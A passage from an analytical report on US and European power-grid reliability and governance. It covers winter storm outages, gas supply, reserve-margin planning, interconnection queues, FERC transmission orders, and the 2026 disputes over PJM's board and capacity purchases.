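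When a system operator owns the wires, there is no boundary between the grid's owner and its operator, but there is still one between the grid and the power plants. Several of the panel's causes arose at that boundary, and a system operator without wires has the same difficulty there. One blackout cannot show whether operators that own their lines are more or less reliable in general, and none of the causes on ENTSO-E's list concerns line ownership.

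The panel also could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes before the blackout. Spain and Portugal had too few phasor measurement units, which take many readings a second against a common clock, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The North American task force had recommended time-synchronized recorders in 2004, after its own investigation. The European panel made 21 recommendations, and its report covers better data sharing between transmission operators and local distribution companies.

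### Texas and its neighbors in February 2021

In Ohio, the Southwest and Iberia, the network failed even though there were enough power plants to supply customers. In winter storms, the problem is usually that too many plants stop working while demand is very high.

The cold wave of February 2021, often called Winter Storm Uri, hit three system operators: ERCOT in Texas, SPP on the Great Plains and MISO in its southern part. ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That is nearly half of its record winter demand. Together, the three operators cut off up to 23,418 MW of demand, which the report calls the largest deliberate disconnection in American history.

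ERCOT accounted for 20,000 MW of this, and SPP and MISO together for the remaining 3,400 or so. In Texas the cuts reached over 4.5 million people and lasted up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, which draws on the same investigation.

ERCOT shed load when it needed to, which the companies in Ohio had failed to do. In 2003 nobody ordered a cut of 1,500 MW, and the whole region lost power. ERCOT ordered a cut 13 times as large in 2021, and local utilities carried it out in time to keep the Texas grid from collapsing. Clear authority to shed load protected the grid, but people still went without power because plants were not producing enough.

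Since all three regions had system operators, the gap between Texas and its neighbors says nothing about the value of having one. The regions differed in other ways:

| | ERCOT | SPP and southern MISO |
|---|---|---|
| **Connections** | A separate grid with a few small direct-current links to the others | Part of the Eastern interconnection, with neighbors that could send power |
| **Ownership** | Mostly separate companies for plants and wires | Mostly integrated utilities under traditional regulation |
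| **Customers cut off at the peak** | 20,000 MW | About 3,400 MW in total |

The connections probably explain much of the difference. SPP and MISO could import power from areas farther east, while Texas had little capacity to import. But stronger connections would not have solved the whole problem for Texas. It needed another 20,000 MW, and its closest neighbors were also short of power, so most of the supply would have had to cross their territory from much farther away.

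Ownership might also have mattered. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for protecting its plants against cold, whereas a competitive generator in Texas had to pay for the work out of its own revenue. However, plants failed in all three regions. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* describes plants across the affected area that broke down, reduced output or failed to start. Texas also had different weather from its northern neighbors, so a researcher would need to compare similar plants in equally severe cold to estimate the effect of ownership.

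The Texas market's shortage prices gave generators a reason to prepare, since a plant that kept running through the storm could earn a great deal, but many plants failed anyway. Some owners may have considered such a storm too unlikely to justify the expense of preparing, and others had working plants but no fuel.

ERCOT could order a plant to run but could not make its owner insulate the pipes years earlier. The power to require weatherization came from the state. *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (ERCOT, 2026) lists mandatory weatherization and inspections among the changes that ERCOT, the state's utility commission and the legislature have made since 2021. FERC and NERC also called for stronger national cold-weather standards.

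### The Southeast in December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott allows a more direct comparison between system operators and integrated utilities. It brought severe cold to much of the eastern United States between December 21 and 26, 2022. Unplanned outages reached 90,500 MW across the Eastern interconnection, and utilities in the Southeast cut off 5,400 MW of customer demand, according to Power Magazine. Those utilities included the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy's companies in the Carolinas, which owned both plants and lines and ran their own control rooms. PJM and MISO ordered no such cuts during the storm.

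In a storm, a large operator can use one company's surplus to cover another's shortage, as the old power pools did when they shared reserves, provided the lines can carry the power. Separate utilities can also buy from each other, but in an emergency each may want to keep its surplus in case another of its own plants fails.

The December 2022 result fits this reasoning, but it is only one storm. Plants failed across the whole interconnection, so working plants alone don't explain why the operators avoided cutting off customers. They may have started with larger reserves, and the cold reached different places at different hours. With less spare capacity, PJM might have had to cut off customers too. The comparison is modest evidence in favor of large operators. It is also evidence against the idea that owning both plants and wires is enough to keep a utility reliable in extreme cold.

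Integrated utilities have a regulator that can examine the whole company. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation into the root causes of problems at two affiliated companies, Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, during Elliott. The same commission had been deciding which plants the companies could build and retire. By contrast, a system operator that finds a weak plant in its region usually has to persuade the plant's owner, a state or FERC to act.

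### Gas supply, which no grid operator controls

Many American power plants burn natural gas as it arrives by pipeline and keep little or none on site. In severe cold, wells and processing equipment can freeze just as households need more gas for heating. MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies, reported in *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact* (2023) that gas production fell sharply during Elliott and pressure in some pipelines dropped to dangerously low levels.

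Power plants can lose a large share of their fuel even when total supply falls only moderately. Suppose a pipeline normally delivers 10 units of gas a day, of which homes use 5, power plants use 4 and 1 is left over. In a storm, deliveries fall to 8 while homes use 7. If homes have priority, the power plants get 1 unit instead of 4. Their fuel has fallen by 75% although supply fell by only 20%, on a day when people also need more electricity. If the power company then cuts electricity to a gas field or an electric pump on the pipeline, even less gas arrives.

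A grid operator knows which plants have offered to run the next day, but it may not know which of them will lack fuel, because an owner may not find out until the night before, or later. The operator cannot order a gas producer to protect its wells or tell a pipeline company whom to supply first. NERC's standards apply to the power plant but not to the wells and pipelines that supply it.

Integrated electric utilities have the same problem because they generally do not own the wells and long-distance pipelines that supply them. Part of the failure during Winter Storm Elliott therefore arose at the boundary between the gas and electricity industries, which exists whether or not electric utilities are integrated. A coordinator in another industry could likewise have full authority over its members and still depend on a supplier it does not control.

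FERC and NERC asked lawmakers to close what Modern Power Systems' *FERC/NERC final report on Storm Elliott* calls a "regulatory blind spot". The investigators counted Elliott as the fifth winter event in 11 years in which plant outages threatened the grid. They recommended federal and state rules to keep gas infrastructure reliable, and a meeting of gas companies, grid operators and gas distributors to improve communication in severe cold, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Companies can arrange better communication themselves, but only a legislature or a regulator with the right powers can make gas producers protect their equipment.

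### Storms that the grid survived

Official investigations usually follow disasters, which makes it hard to tell which weaknesses matter most. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed several times before August 2003 without causing a blackout. Other utilities may have had equally poor software and taller trees under their lines, but nobody investigated them because they had no blackout. Studying only the failures can make a common fault look like a sure cause of disaster and hide the precautions that worked elsewhere.

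FERC and NERC have recently begun to review winters in which the grid held up, which helps to correct this bias. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the storms covered different areas:

| Period | Unplanned loss of generation | Customers deliberately cut off |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2021** | 34,000 MW on average for over two days, in ERCOT alone | 23,418 MW |
| **December 2022** | 90,500 MW in the Eastern interconnection | 5,400 MW |
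| **January 2025** | 71,022 MW at the peak, in the Eastern and Texas interconnections | None |
| **January–February 2026** | Similar to January 2025 | No significant disruptions, according to FERC |

In January 2025 four storms in 22 days caused very large plant outages, but operators did not have to cut off firm customers. At one point of high demand, PJM was exporting 7,650 MW to its neighbors, according to Utility Dive's report on the official review. Several companies had also postponed transmission line maintenance earlier than in previous storms, which left more capacity to move power between regions. The review also credited better communication with the gas industry, and several companies said that batteries had helped.

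Winter Storm Fern was a harder test a year later. Between January 23 and February 10, 2026, grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, according to Power Magazine. Jim Robb, NERC's president, called it a near miss. In September 2026, FERC announced that a joint review of Fern and a second storm, Gianna, had found plant outages about as large as in January 2025, only a moderate decline in gas production, and no significant disruption to either the electric or the gas system.

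FERC and NERC attribute the improvement to mandatory cold-weather standards, lessons from earlier investigations, early decisions to start plants and better awareness of conditions. They also credit the Secretary of Energy's emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which can require plants to run. Those orders made more generation available to the operators.

The announcement does not separate the effects of these measures, and FERC and NERC were partly judging their own work, since NERC wrote the standards, FERC approved them, and both had made the earlier recommendations. The storms may also have been easier on the most vulnerable plants and gas fields. Still, two successive winters brought large plant outages without a repeat of 2021 or 2022, which is reasonable evidence that preparation has improved but weaker evidence that any single cause, including the system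 operators, was responsible.

FERC lists three remaining weaknesses: too little gas infrastructure, poor coordination between the gas and electricity industries, and inaccurate demand forecasts. Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*, told a House subcommittee in March that the central problem was electricity demand growing faster than supply. An operator can make better use of existing plants during a storm, but other people decided years earlier how many to build.

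## Planning records: who forecasts, who decides and who builds

An integrated utility planned its plants and lines together in one office, usually under one state commission. It had a legal duty to serve everyone in its territory, so if supply ran short, it was clear which company was responsible.

This arrangement also produced expensive mistakes. Demand growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, but many utilities kept building for the earlier growth rate, and their customers paid for much of the surplus capacity.

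Where generators are separate and a system operator runs the grid, no single company has to make sure that the region has enough capacity. Local utilities and other suppliers forecast their customers' demand. The operator combines the forecasts and estimates how much capacity the region needs. Generating companies decide whether to build plants, the owners of the wires build most of the lines, and states approve the sites.

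### One shortage in ten years

Planners first need to decide how much capacity is enough. Most North American targets allow one shortage in ten years, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). A shortage here means load shedding because the available plants cannot meet demand. Planners simulate many possible years of weather, demand and plant failures, and add capacity until shortages are rare enough. They then express the result as a reserve margin:

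reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

Suppose a region needs 1,000 MW on 20 high-demand days a year and much less on the others. Its plants produce 100 MW each, and on any day each has a 5% chance of being out of service, independently of the rest. The region runs short on a high-demand day if fewer than ten plants are working.

| Plants | Reserve margin | Chance of a shortage on a hard day | Expected shortage days in ten years |
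|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 80 |
| 11 | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 12 | 20% | 2% | 4 |
| 13 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.6 |

The region needs 13 plants, which gives it a margin of 30%. A region with ten times the demand and the same kind of plant would need a margin of only 12%, because failures average out over more plants. The old power pools saved money on reserves for the same reason.

Severe cold can make this calculation badly wrong, because many plants then fail together. If every plant's chance of failure rose to 20% on one of the 20 hard days each year, the region with 13 plants would have a 25% chance of a shortage that day. Over ten years, those days would add 2.5 expected shortages.

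The standard also doesn't account for how long a shortage lasts or how many customers lose power. NERC therefore now also considers simulated hours of shortage, and treats more than 2.4 hours a year, equivalent to one full day in ten years, as high risk. Both measures matter in Texas, where NERC projects a 2029 summer margin of 30.8%, more than twice the 13.8% target, but its simulations still show 3.64 hours of shortage a year. Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026) cites the evening drop in solar output and rising winter risk.

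### When the margin falls short

An American system operator rarely builds anything, and the independence rule keeps it out of the generation business. It can warn others of a shortage or pay them to supply capacity. Walton (2026) reports in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* that New York's operator forecast in November 2026 that the state would be short about 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036. That gives developers and state officials about seven years to respond.

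PJM has less time. It runs auctions that pay plant owners to promise to be available in a future year. In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that it had secured 149,182 MW for the year beginning in June 2028, which was 6,831 MW below its one-in-ten requirement. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, and before these two auctions PJM's region as a whole had never missed the target. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, so it does not treat blackouts as certain, but it would operate with smaller reserves and more risk.

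The auction price reached its cap of $325 per MW per day, but only 525 MW of the capacity sold came from new plants and upgrades. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system does not bring new capacity online (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The result supports her conclusion about this auction, but not necessarily about auctions in general. The price could not rise above the cap, which PJM had agreed with state governors and FERC, so nobody knows how much new capacity a higher price would have attracted. PJM also held the auction less than two years before the plants would have to run, instead of the usual three.

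PJM then proposed a one-time purchase of new capacity under commitments of up to 15 years. FERC accepted most of the design on September 29, 2026, but suspended it for five months, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The largest unresolved issue is who pays. Buying the full amount at the proposed ceiling on the average price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, so each local utility has a reason to argue that the growth in demand occurred outside its area.

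PJM's amended plan would charge each area according to how much its large customers, mainly data centers, have grown since the summer of 2026. PJM hopes to open bidding in March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM can bill local suppliers, but state regulators decide how much of the bill reaches households. PJM has said the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Sellers have until the 2032–33 delivery year to put their plants into service, four years after the shortage that prompted the purchase.

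MISO expects to have enough capacity for the winter of 2026–27. Owners offered about 134.7 gigawatts against a forecast peak of 113.4 gigawatts, according to T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027* (2026). Most of MISO's members are integrated utilities, and NERC notes that utilities and regulators there have a statutory duty to ensure reliability. MISO's warnings of a shortage therefore go to companies that must act on them. This may partly explain why MISO differs from PJM, though PJM also faces faster growth in demand.

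### Studying a new plant before it connects

A developer needs permission to connect a power plant to the grid. Engineers at the operator, or at the local utility where there is no operator, add the plant to a computer model of the grid and simulate equipment failures to find which lines and substations would overload. The developer usually pays for the upgrades. The list of projects waiting for this process is called the interconnection queue.

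Grid companies used to study projects one at a time, in order of arrival, which worked badly once applications multiplied. The grid might have room for two plants but need a $50 million transformer for a third. If a developer ahead in the queue withdrew, the third plant might no longer need the transformer, and the engineers had to repeat the study. Developers could learn what it would cost to connect at a location only by applying, so many submitted several projects and kept the cheapest.

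In July 2023, FERC issued Order 2023, which required grid companies to study projects in groups and ask for larger deposits and earlier proof of access to land. A federal appeals court upheld the order in full on July 31, 2026, according to White & Case's *DC Circuit upholds interconnection reforms of FERC Order No. 2023* (2026).

PJM's first group under its own version of this reform began with 306 projects, of which 216 reached the second phase and 130 the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The main engineering studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases.

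Developers have also withdrawn many projects nationally. In *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, Zhang and Talley (2026) report that developers withdrew 733 GW of projects in 2025, and credit the higher deposits and stricter land rules. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports that developers withdrew another 245 GW in the first half of 2026 and applied to connect 224 GW, which left 1,919 GW in the queue at the end of June. Both counts come from the same data vendor. In *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, Wilson (2026) reports from a separate count that the queues of the seven system operators also shrank, by 460 GW between 2023 and 2026.

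A shorter queue could mean that planners have removed speculative projects or that developers have given up on useful ones, so the share of projects with an approved connection agreement is a better sign of progress. S&P Global (2026) reports that this share has risen to over 22%. A FERC official said in October 2026 that the connection process now takes 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

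Projects that reached construction in 2025 had entered the queue under the old rules. They took an average of 2.9 years in Texas and more than seven in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. Texas is faster partly because a plant there can connect without first paying for distant upgrades. In exchange, the owner accepts that ERCOT will cut the plant's output when the lines are full.

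A project with an approved connection may still not be built. In December 2025, more than 70 GW of projects in MISO had signed agreements but were not yet running. Projects also face obstacles that an operator does not control. In PJM, NERC reports local opposition, slow state and local permits, supply problems and difficulty raising money.

### Planning lines for a whole region

FERC has gradually required transmission providers, including system operators, to plan together. In Order 890, issued in 2007, it told them to open their planning to customers and neighbors, share their data and assumptions, and consider comments, but it did not require them to agree on a regional plan.

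In Order 1000, issued in 2011, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required transmission utilities to join a regional process that produces a transmission plan. They also had to set a formula in advance for sharing the cost of lines selected under the plan, and areas that gained nothing from a line could not be made to pay for it. FERC also required utilities to remove from their federal tariffs any provision giving existing utilities the automatic first claim to build these lines.

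FERC issued Order 1920 in May 2024, its first major update of these rules since Order 1000, according to Global Transmission's *US grid experts flag challenges as FERC faces lengthy Order 1920 compliance* (2026). FERC had found that planners were not looking far enough ahead. FERC's *Building for the Future Through Electric Regional Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation* (2025), a later clarification, restates the central requirement to conduct long-term regional planning. This planning must cover at least 20 years and several possible futures.

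FERC also gave states a larger role. Under Order 1920-A, planners must file any cost-sharing proposal that the states in a region agree on, and must consult the states before changing the formula later, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Order No. 1920-A Expanding State Oversight Over Long-Term Regional Planning*. A federal appeals court heard challenges to Order 1920 on September 15, 2026, but had not ruled when Harvard EELP's *Regional Transmission Planning Rule* last recorded the case's status. FERC was still reviewing most regions' compliance plans.

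FERC can require transmission providers to plan, and it can reject an unfair formula. But Order 1920 does not require planners to select any particular line, and FERC usually cannot make a state approve a route. Participants also dispute who controls the planning rules, as in a PJM case that the D.C. Circuit (2026) decided in June.

Cost sharing is often the hardest part. A $900 million line might, for example, save customers in one state $700 million and those in another $500 million. If the states pay in proportion to their benefits, they owe $525 million and $375 million, and both save more than they pay. But if the second state's regulators think the line would save their customers only $300 million, they will refuse to pay $375 million. The first state will not pay $900 million to save $700 million, so the line isn't built, even though it would have saved the two states $1.2 billion.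 Estimates of savings over several decades are uncertain enough for both states to argue in good faith.

MISO's multi-value projects show that a regional plan can overcome this. In December 2011 MISO's board approved 17 projects as a package, intended to carry wind power, improve reliability and reduce congestion across several states. MISO divided the cost among customers throughout the region it then covered, in proportion to their electricity use. A package makes such a formula easier to defend, because most areas gain from at least some of the lines. Some states still objected, but a federal appeals court upheld the formula in 2013. The last line, between Iowa and Wisconsin, entered service only in 2024, after litigation over its route through a wildlife refuge.

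Texas was faster. Its legislature ordered a network of lines to windy areas in 2005, and companies finished the network around the start of 2014. One state commission chose the zones, approved the routes and charged customers across the Texas grid. The comparison suggests that a region can plan lines without integrated utilities, but builds them sooner when one authority controls both the routes and the cost sharing. These are two of the best-known successes, so they are weak evidence of how often regional plans work.

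Lines between regions have a weaker record. Order 1000 required neighboring regions to exchange data and look for useful joint projects, but not to produce a joint plan. A line between regions may therefore have to pass each region's selection process, and the regions must agree on how to divide the cost. NERC found that only about 4% of the projects in its 2025 assessment would support transfers between neighboring systems, down from 6% a year earlier. The percentage alone does not show that planners are building too few of these lines, but the blackouts and storms of the past two decades repeatedly exposed problems at the borders between systems, where the planning rules are weakest.

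Wires owners can also plan local projects outside the regional selection process and charge only customers in their own area. This suits urgent repairs and minor upgrades. But an owner generally earns a return on both local and regional lines, and fewer outsiders can block a local one. So several owners could each replace an old line when one larger regional line would have served them all at lower cost.

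### NERC's ten-year outlook

NERC assesses each year whether plans across North America will provide enough supply. In its 2025 assessment, published in January 2026, it expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centers. It had forecast growth of 55 GW in 2022, 80 GW in 2023 and 132 GW in 2024. An integrated utility would also have had trouble planning for a forecast that quadrupled in three years, so the separation of firms does not explain the whole gap between demand and supply.

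Utilities and grid planners make the forecasts. NERC says they count data centers only once developers have made commitments, but a data center's owner can still delay or cancel. Newer ERCOT and PJM forecasts, completed too late for the assessment, show that some large projects have slowed or failed to appear in the near term, while requests for later years keep rising. PJM plans a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more, partly to improve its forecasts, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

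NERC says its projections are not predictions. They assume that companies finish new plants and lines on time and retire old ones as announced, and both assumptions can fail. Of nearly 900 transmission projects, at least 390 were already behind schedule. But NERC also left out most of the plants that MISO, PJM and SPP are rushing through special connection programs, and MISO's projected shortfall would disappear if its program went to plan. John Moura, who directs the assessments, told reporters that the report shows a "risk trajectory—not certainties" and is not an indictment of the areas at risk.

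The FERC official who spoke in October 2026 still cited the 224 GW forecast as the latest. NERC's newer summer assessment, from May 2026, covers only one season. In it, NERC found enough supply everywhere for normal peak demand and listed three areas at elevated risk, down from six, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). NERC warned against reading this as a decline in overall risk.

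The long-term assessment allows a rough comparison of areas in the United States with and without a system operator:

| Highest risk in 2026–2030 | Areas mainly run by a system operator | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | MISO, PJM, Texas | Northwest, Basin (around Utah and southern Idaho) |
| **Elevated** | SPP, New England, New York | Carolinas |
| **Normal** | California | Florida, Southeast, Tennessee Valley, Rocky Mountains, Southwest |

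Six of the seven operator areas are at elevated or high risk, compared with three of the eight others. This fits the theory that an operator is better at restoring coordination of existing plants than of investment. The evidence is weak, though, because data centers have concentrated in PJM and Texas, and because MISO and SPP consist mostly of integrated utilities. The Northwest and Basin areas, where integrated utilities still do much of the planning, are also at high risk.

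## Case studies of who controls the operators and the rule-maker

FERC requires a regional operator to be independent of the companies that trade in its market. But those companies own the equipment, know how it works and pay the operator's costs, so no operator can exclude them from its decisions. An operator's independence depends on who chooses the board, who votes on the rules, who can ask FERC to change them, and how easily a company can leave.

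Ownership and control of system operators vary widely. When Pollitt compared operators in 2011, market companies owned 80% of Argentina's operator and a ministry owned the rest. In Australia, governments held 60% and industry 40%. Alberta and Ontario had created their operators by statute as public corporations. PJM has no shareholders, so its members have much of the control that owners would have.

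### How PJM's members vote

PJM had 1,111 members in January 2026, according to its committee minutes (PJM, 2026). *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) explains that the members elect the nine voting members of PJM's board. PJM's president also sits on the board, without a vote. An eight-person nominating committee picks the candidates, and those elected serve three-year terms, according to a May press release (PJM, 2026).

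In 2025 PJM's members refused to re-elect two directors, and PJM had to ask FERC for more time to find candidates, RTO Insider reported. The vote alone doesn't prove that members were punishing them for a particular decision. Still, a director who wants a second term needs the approval of the companies the board oversees.

Members also vote on major changes to the rules, in five sectors. PJM calculates the share of each sector that voted in favor, as a number from 0 to 1, and adds the five numbers. A proposal needs a total above 3.335 out of 5, or about two-thirds. The sectors differ greatly in size, so the outcome can depart a long way from a simple count of votes. Here is an invented example:

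| Sector | Votes cast | Votes in favor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Generation owners | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Electric distributors | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| End-use customers | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Other suppliers | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| **Total** | 300 | 250 (83%) | 3.0, so the proposal fails |

Any two sectors can block a proposal if their members vote together. The customer sector cannot block one alone, because the other four sectors can still reach a total of 4. Altenburg counts 22 voting members in the customer sector, including large industrial companies and municipal authorities. Another 15 voters in the sector are state consumer advocates, who represent households.

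The system works smoothly for routine business. On July 28, 2026, a change in payments to flexible power plants scored 4.756 and won a PJM committee's endorsement, according to minutes from PJM (2026). Members find it much harder to agree when a rule moves large sums between sectors. In 2023, they considered 20 proposals for changing the capacity market, and none won enough support, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Committee (MC)*.

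### Who can ask FERC for a change

The Federal Power Act provides two ways to change an operator's rules. Under section 205, a utility or operator files a proposal and must show that it is "just and reasonable." FERC must generally accept a proposal that passes this test, even if the commissioners would have preferred another. Under section 206, anyone can complain and FERC can act on its own initiative, but the complainant or FERC must first prove that the existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. FERC can then choose the replacement.

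The party with section 205 rights therefore has a large advantage, because it chooses the proposal that everyone else has to argue about. PJM holds these rights for most of its rules, but it needs its members' approval before it can use them to change its Operating Agreement, which covers board elections and the members' voting process. Without that approval, the board usually has to take the harder route under section 206.

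The owners of the wires kept the right to file for changes in their rates. In 2002, in a case that utilities in PJM had brought, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FERC could not force them to give up that right. The owners have since proposed letting PJM make grid-planning decisions without the Members Committee's approval. FERC rejected the plan, and the same court upheld the rejection in June 2026, according to *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid, 2026).

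PJM's emergency purchase of generating capacity is good evidence that its board can act independently of the members on a matter within its own filing rights, where it does not need their consent. In the summer of 2026, one proposal, from a coalition of members, won the required two-thirds majority. The board, whose directors the members had elected, rejected it on July 27 because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" that PJM would obtain the missing capacity, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). The board told PJM to file a different plan with FERC.

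Members have less influence through their fees than through their votes. PJM recovers its costs through charges that FERC approves, so a company that dislikes a decision can't withhold its share.

Operators also have market monitors, who look for companies that manipulate prices and for flaws in the market's design. A monitor employed by the operator may find it hard to criticize the operator. In 2007 Joseph Bowring, who then headed PJM's internal monitoring unit, told FERC that PJM's managers had interfered with his work. Under the settlement that followed, an outside company led by Bowring took over the monitoring.

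### Governors, the White House and PJM in 2025–26

For years few people outside the industry cared how PJM chose its directors. That changed when capacity became expensive. PJM paid plant owners $28.92 per MW per day to be available in the year from June 2024, and $269.92 for the following year. The annual cost of capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion by the auction for 2028–29, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*

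Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania took legal action and reached a settlement with PJM that limited prices to between $175 and $325 for two years. In January 2025 he also threatened to pull his state out of PJM. A year later, on January 16, 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint statement of principles, which Mondaq's *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* summarizes. They asked PJM to:

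- buy new capacity in an emergency auction, with commitments of 15 years;
- charge suppliers whose new data centers had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to cut consumption in a shortage;
- extend the price limits for two more auctions;
- reform the capacity market and connect new plants faster.

PJM has since extended the limits and proposed the auction, so a coalition of elected officials had more influence on the largest decisions of 2026 than the ordinary committee process did. This may have been justified, since voters in those states pay the bills. It is also risky, because a governor facing an election has a strong reason to want low prices now, even if higher prices would bring more power plants later.

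FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on July 23, 2026. *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026) reports that FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told PJM's members that if they could not agree on credible reforms by the end of September, FERC would use its full legal authority to impose them. Commissioners described the members' process as complex and opaque. According to Mondaq's *FERC Holds Conference to Consider Major PJM Governance Reforms*, participants discussed giving PJM's board more authority, expanding PJM's filing rights, involving states more formally and making members' votes advisory.

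PJM's managers wanted reforms that would let PJM act "with greater speed/efficiency" while still hearing everyone, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026). On September 30, the members voted on three plans, one each from the managers, the consumer advocates and a group of member companies. Only the companies' plan won two-thirds of the vote. PJM told FERC that neither of the other plans had won a simple majority.

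The members approved the legal text of their plan on November 18, according to Willis, in *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians’ Hands on the Grid*, a commentary by a gas-industry writer who sides with the companies. His account allows a comparison:

| | PJM managers' plan, August 2026 | Members' package, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Board terms** | Nine years, up from three | Four years, with a limit of three terms |
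| **Members' votes** | Advisory only | Still binding on important matters |
| **States' role in choosing the board** | State appointees on the nominating committee | One voting seat on that committee |
| **State proposals on capacity** | Reach FERC with support from a simple majority of members | Reach FERC only with two-thirds support |

The last row matters because, under the members' package, generation and transmission owners could keep a state's proposal from reaching FERC by this route. If all the customers and distributors supported the proposal, along with 60% of the suppliers and 10% each of the generation and transmission owners, it would score 2.8 out of 5. That would be enough under the managers' plan if PJM counted a simple majority by sector, but it falls well short of the members' threshold.

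The members offered to add governors' offices to the existing organization of state regulators, let states help set PJM's yearly priorities, and refer to the public interest in the Operating Agreement. State officials still complained that the plan made them "supplicants before the private Members" and promised to oppose it. Willis answers that companies with billions invested in the grid should have a large say in how it is run. Their investment gives them a reason to want the grid to work, but also to resist reforms that would reduce their income.

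As of late November 2026, FERC had not yet decided whether the package was good enough. If PJM files it under section 205, FERC must decide whether it is just and reasonable, and cannot reject it merely because the managers' plan was better. FERC could credibly threaten to impose its own design under section 206, but that power is untested and its limits are unclear. Peskoe (2026) argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* that the commission can change who holds filing rights and adjust the nominating committee. But the 2002 ruling protects some of the wires owners' rights, and in 2004 the same court held that FERC could not replace the board of California's operator.

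The argument over capacity also continues. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that the Department of Energy backed FERC's suspension of the emergency purchase, in what appears to be the department's first such filing in at least five years. Monterose (2026) reports in *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* that consumer advocates asked FERC on November 30 to postpone the next regular auction, due in December.

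New voting rules would not by themselves end the shortage. PJM's spokesman told Reuters that its planners can influence how quickly they study new plants (The Business Times, *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*), but other companies have to build them. PJM's managers acknowledged this in August when they suggested an agreement in which each state would "endeavor" to have enough capacity for its own demand by June 2035. If states took that literally, they would lose some of the benefit of sharing capacity, because their demand does not all peak at the same hour.

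### The right to leave

A governor cannot withdraw a state from PJM in a single step, because utilities, not states, hand over control of their lines. The state would have to persuade or compel its utilities to leave and then find someone else to run the grid. The 2002 ruling limited FERC's power to stop utilities from leaving, since the court rejected a requirement that they get approval under the law on asset transfers before withdrawing.

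Long-term commitments make leaving more expensive. PJM's first version of the emergency purchase would have required a departing transmission owner to honor its share of the 15-year contracts by signing a separate agreement, paying to connect the new plants back to PJM, or paying off the remaining commitment early. At the proposed price ceiling, the full purchase would cost up to $20.8 billion over 15 years, before subtracting any money the plants earned elsewhere. If one utility's area accounted for a tenth of that, its exit bill could reach about $2 billion. FERC thought the rule might be unfair because the transmission owner would pay for capacity that benefits the companies supplying customers, according to National Law Review.

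Some exit cost is reasonable, since otherwise a company could join in a purchase and leave before paying its share. But if leaving is too expensive, an operator can ignore its members' complaints about cost or quality.

The western United States shows what can happen when it is easy to leave a coordinator. After the 2011 blackout, WECC, the regional reliability body, moved its reliability coordinator role to a separate company, Peak Reliability. From 2014, Peak watched nearly all of the Western interconnection outside Alberta. It owned no plants or wires and ran no market, so it was about as independent of electricity traders as a coordinator can be.

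Peak's weakness was financial. In January 2018 California's operator announced that it would leave, become its own coordinator and offer the same service to others at a lower price. Peak had been working with a PJM subsidiary on a market that would have competed with California's. When a coordinator's costs are mostly fixed, each departure raises the price for the remaining members. If a member that pays a third of the budget leaves, the others have to pay 50% more for the same service, which gives them a reason to leave too. Peak decided in July 2018 to close and stopped work in December 2019.

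California's operator took over most of the territory. The Southwest Power Pool, a utility in British Columbia and a smaller company called Gridforce took the rest, while Alberta's operator kept its own area. This raised the number of coordinators in the interconnection from two to five.

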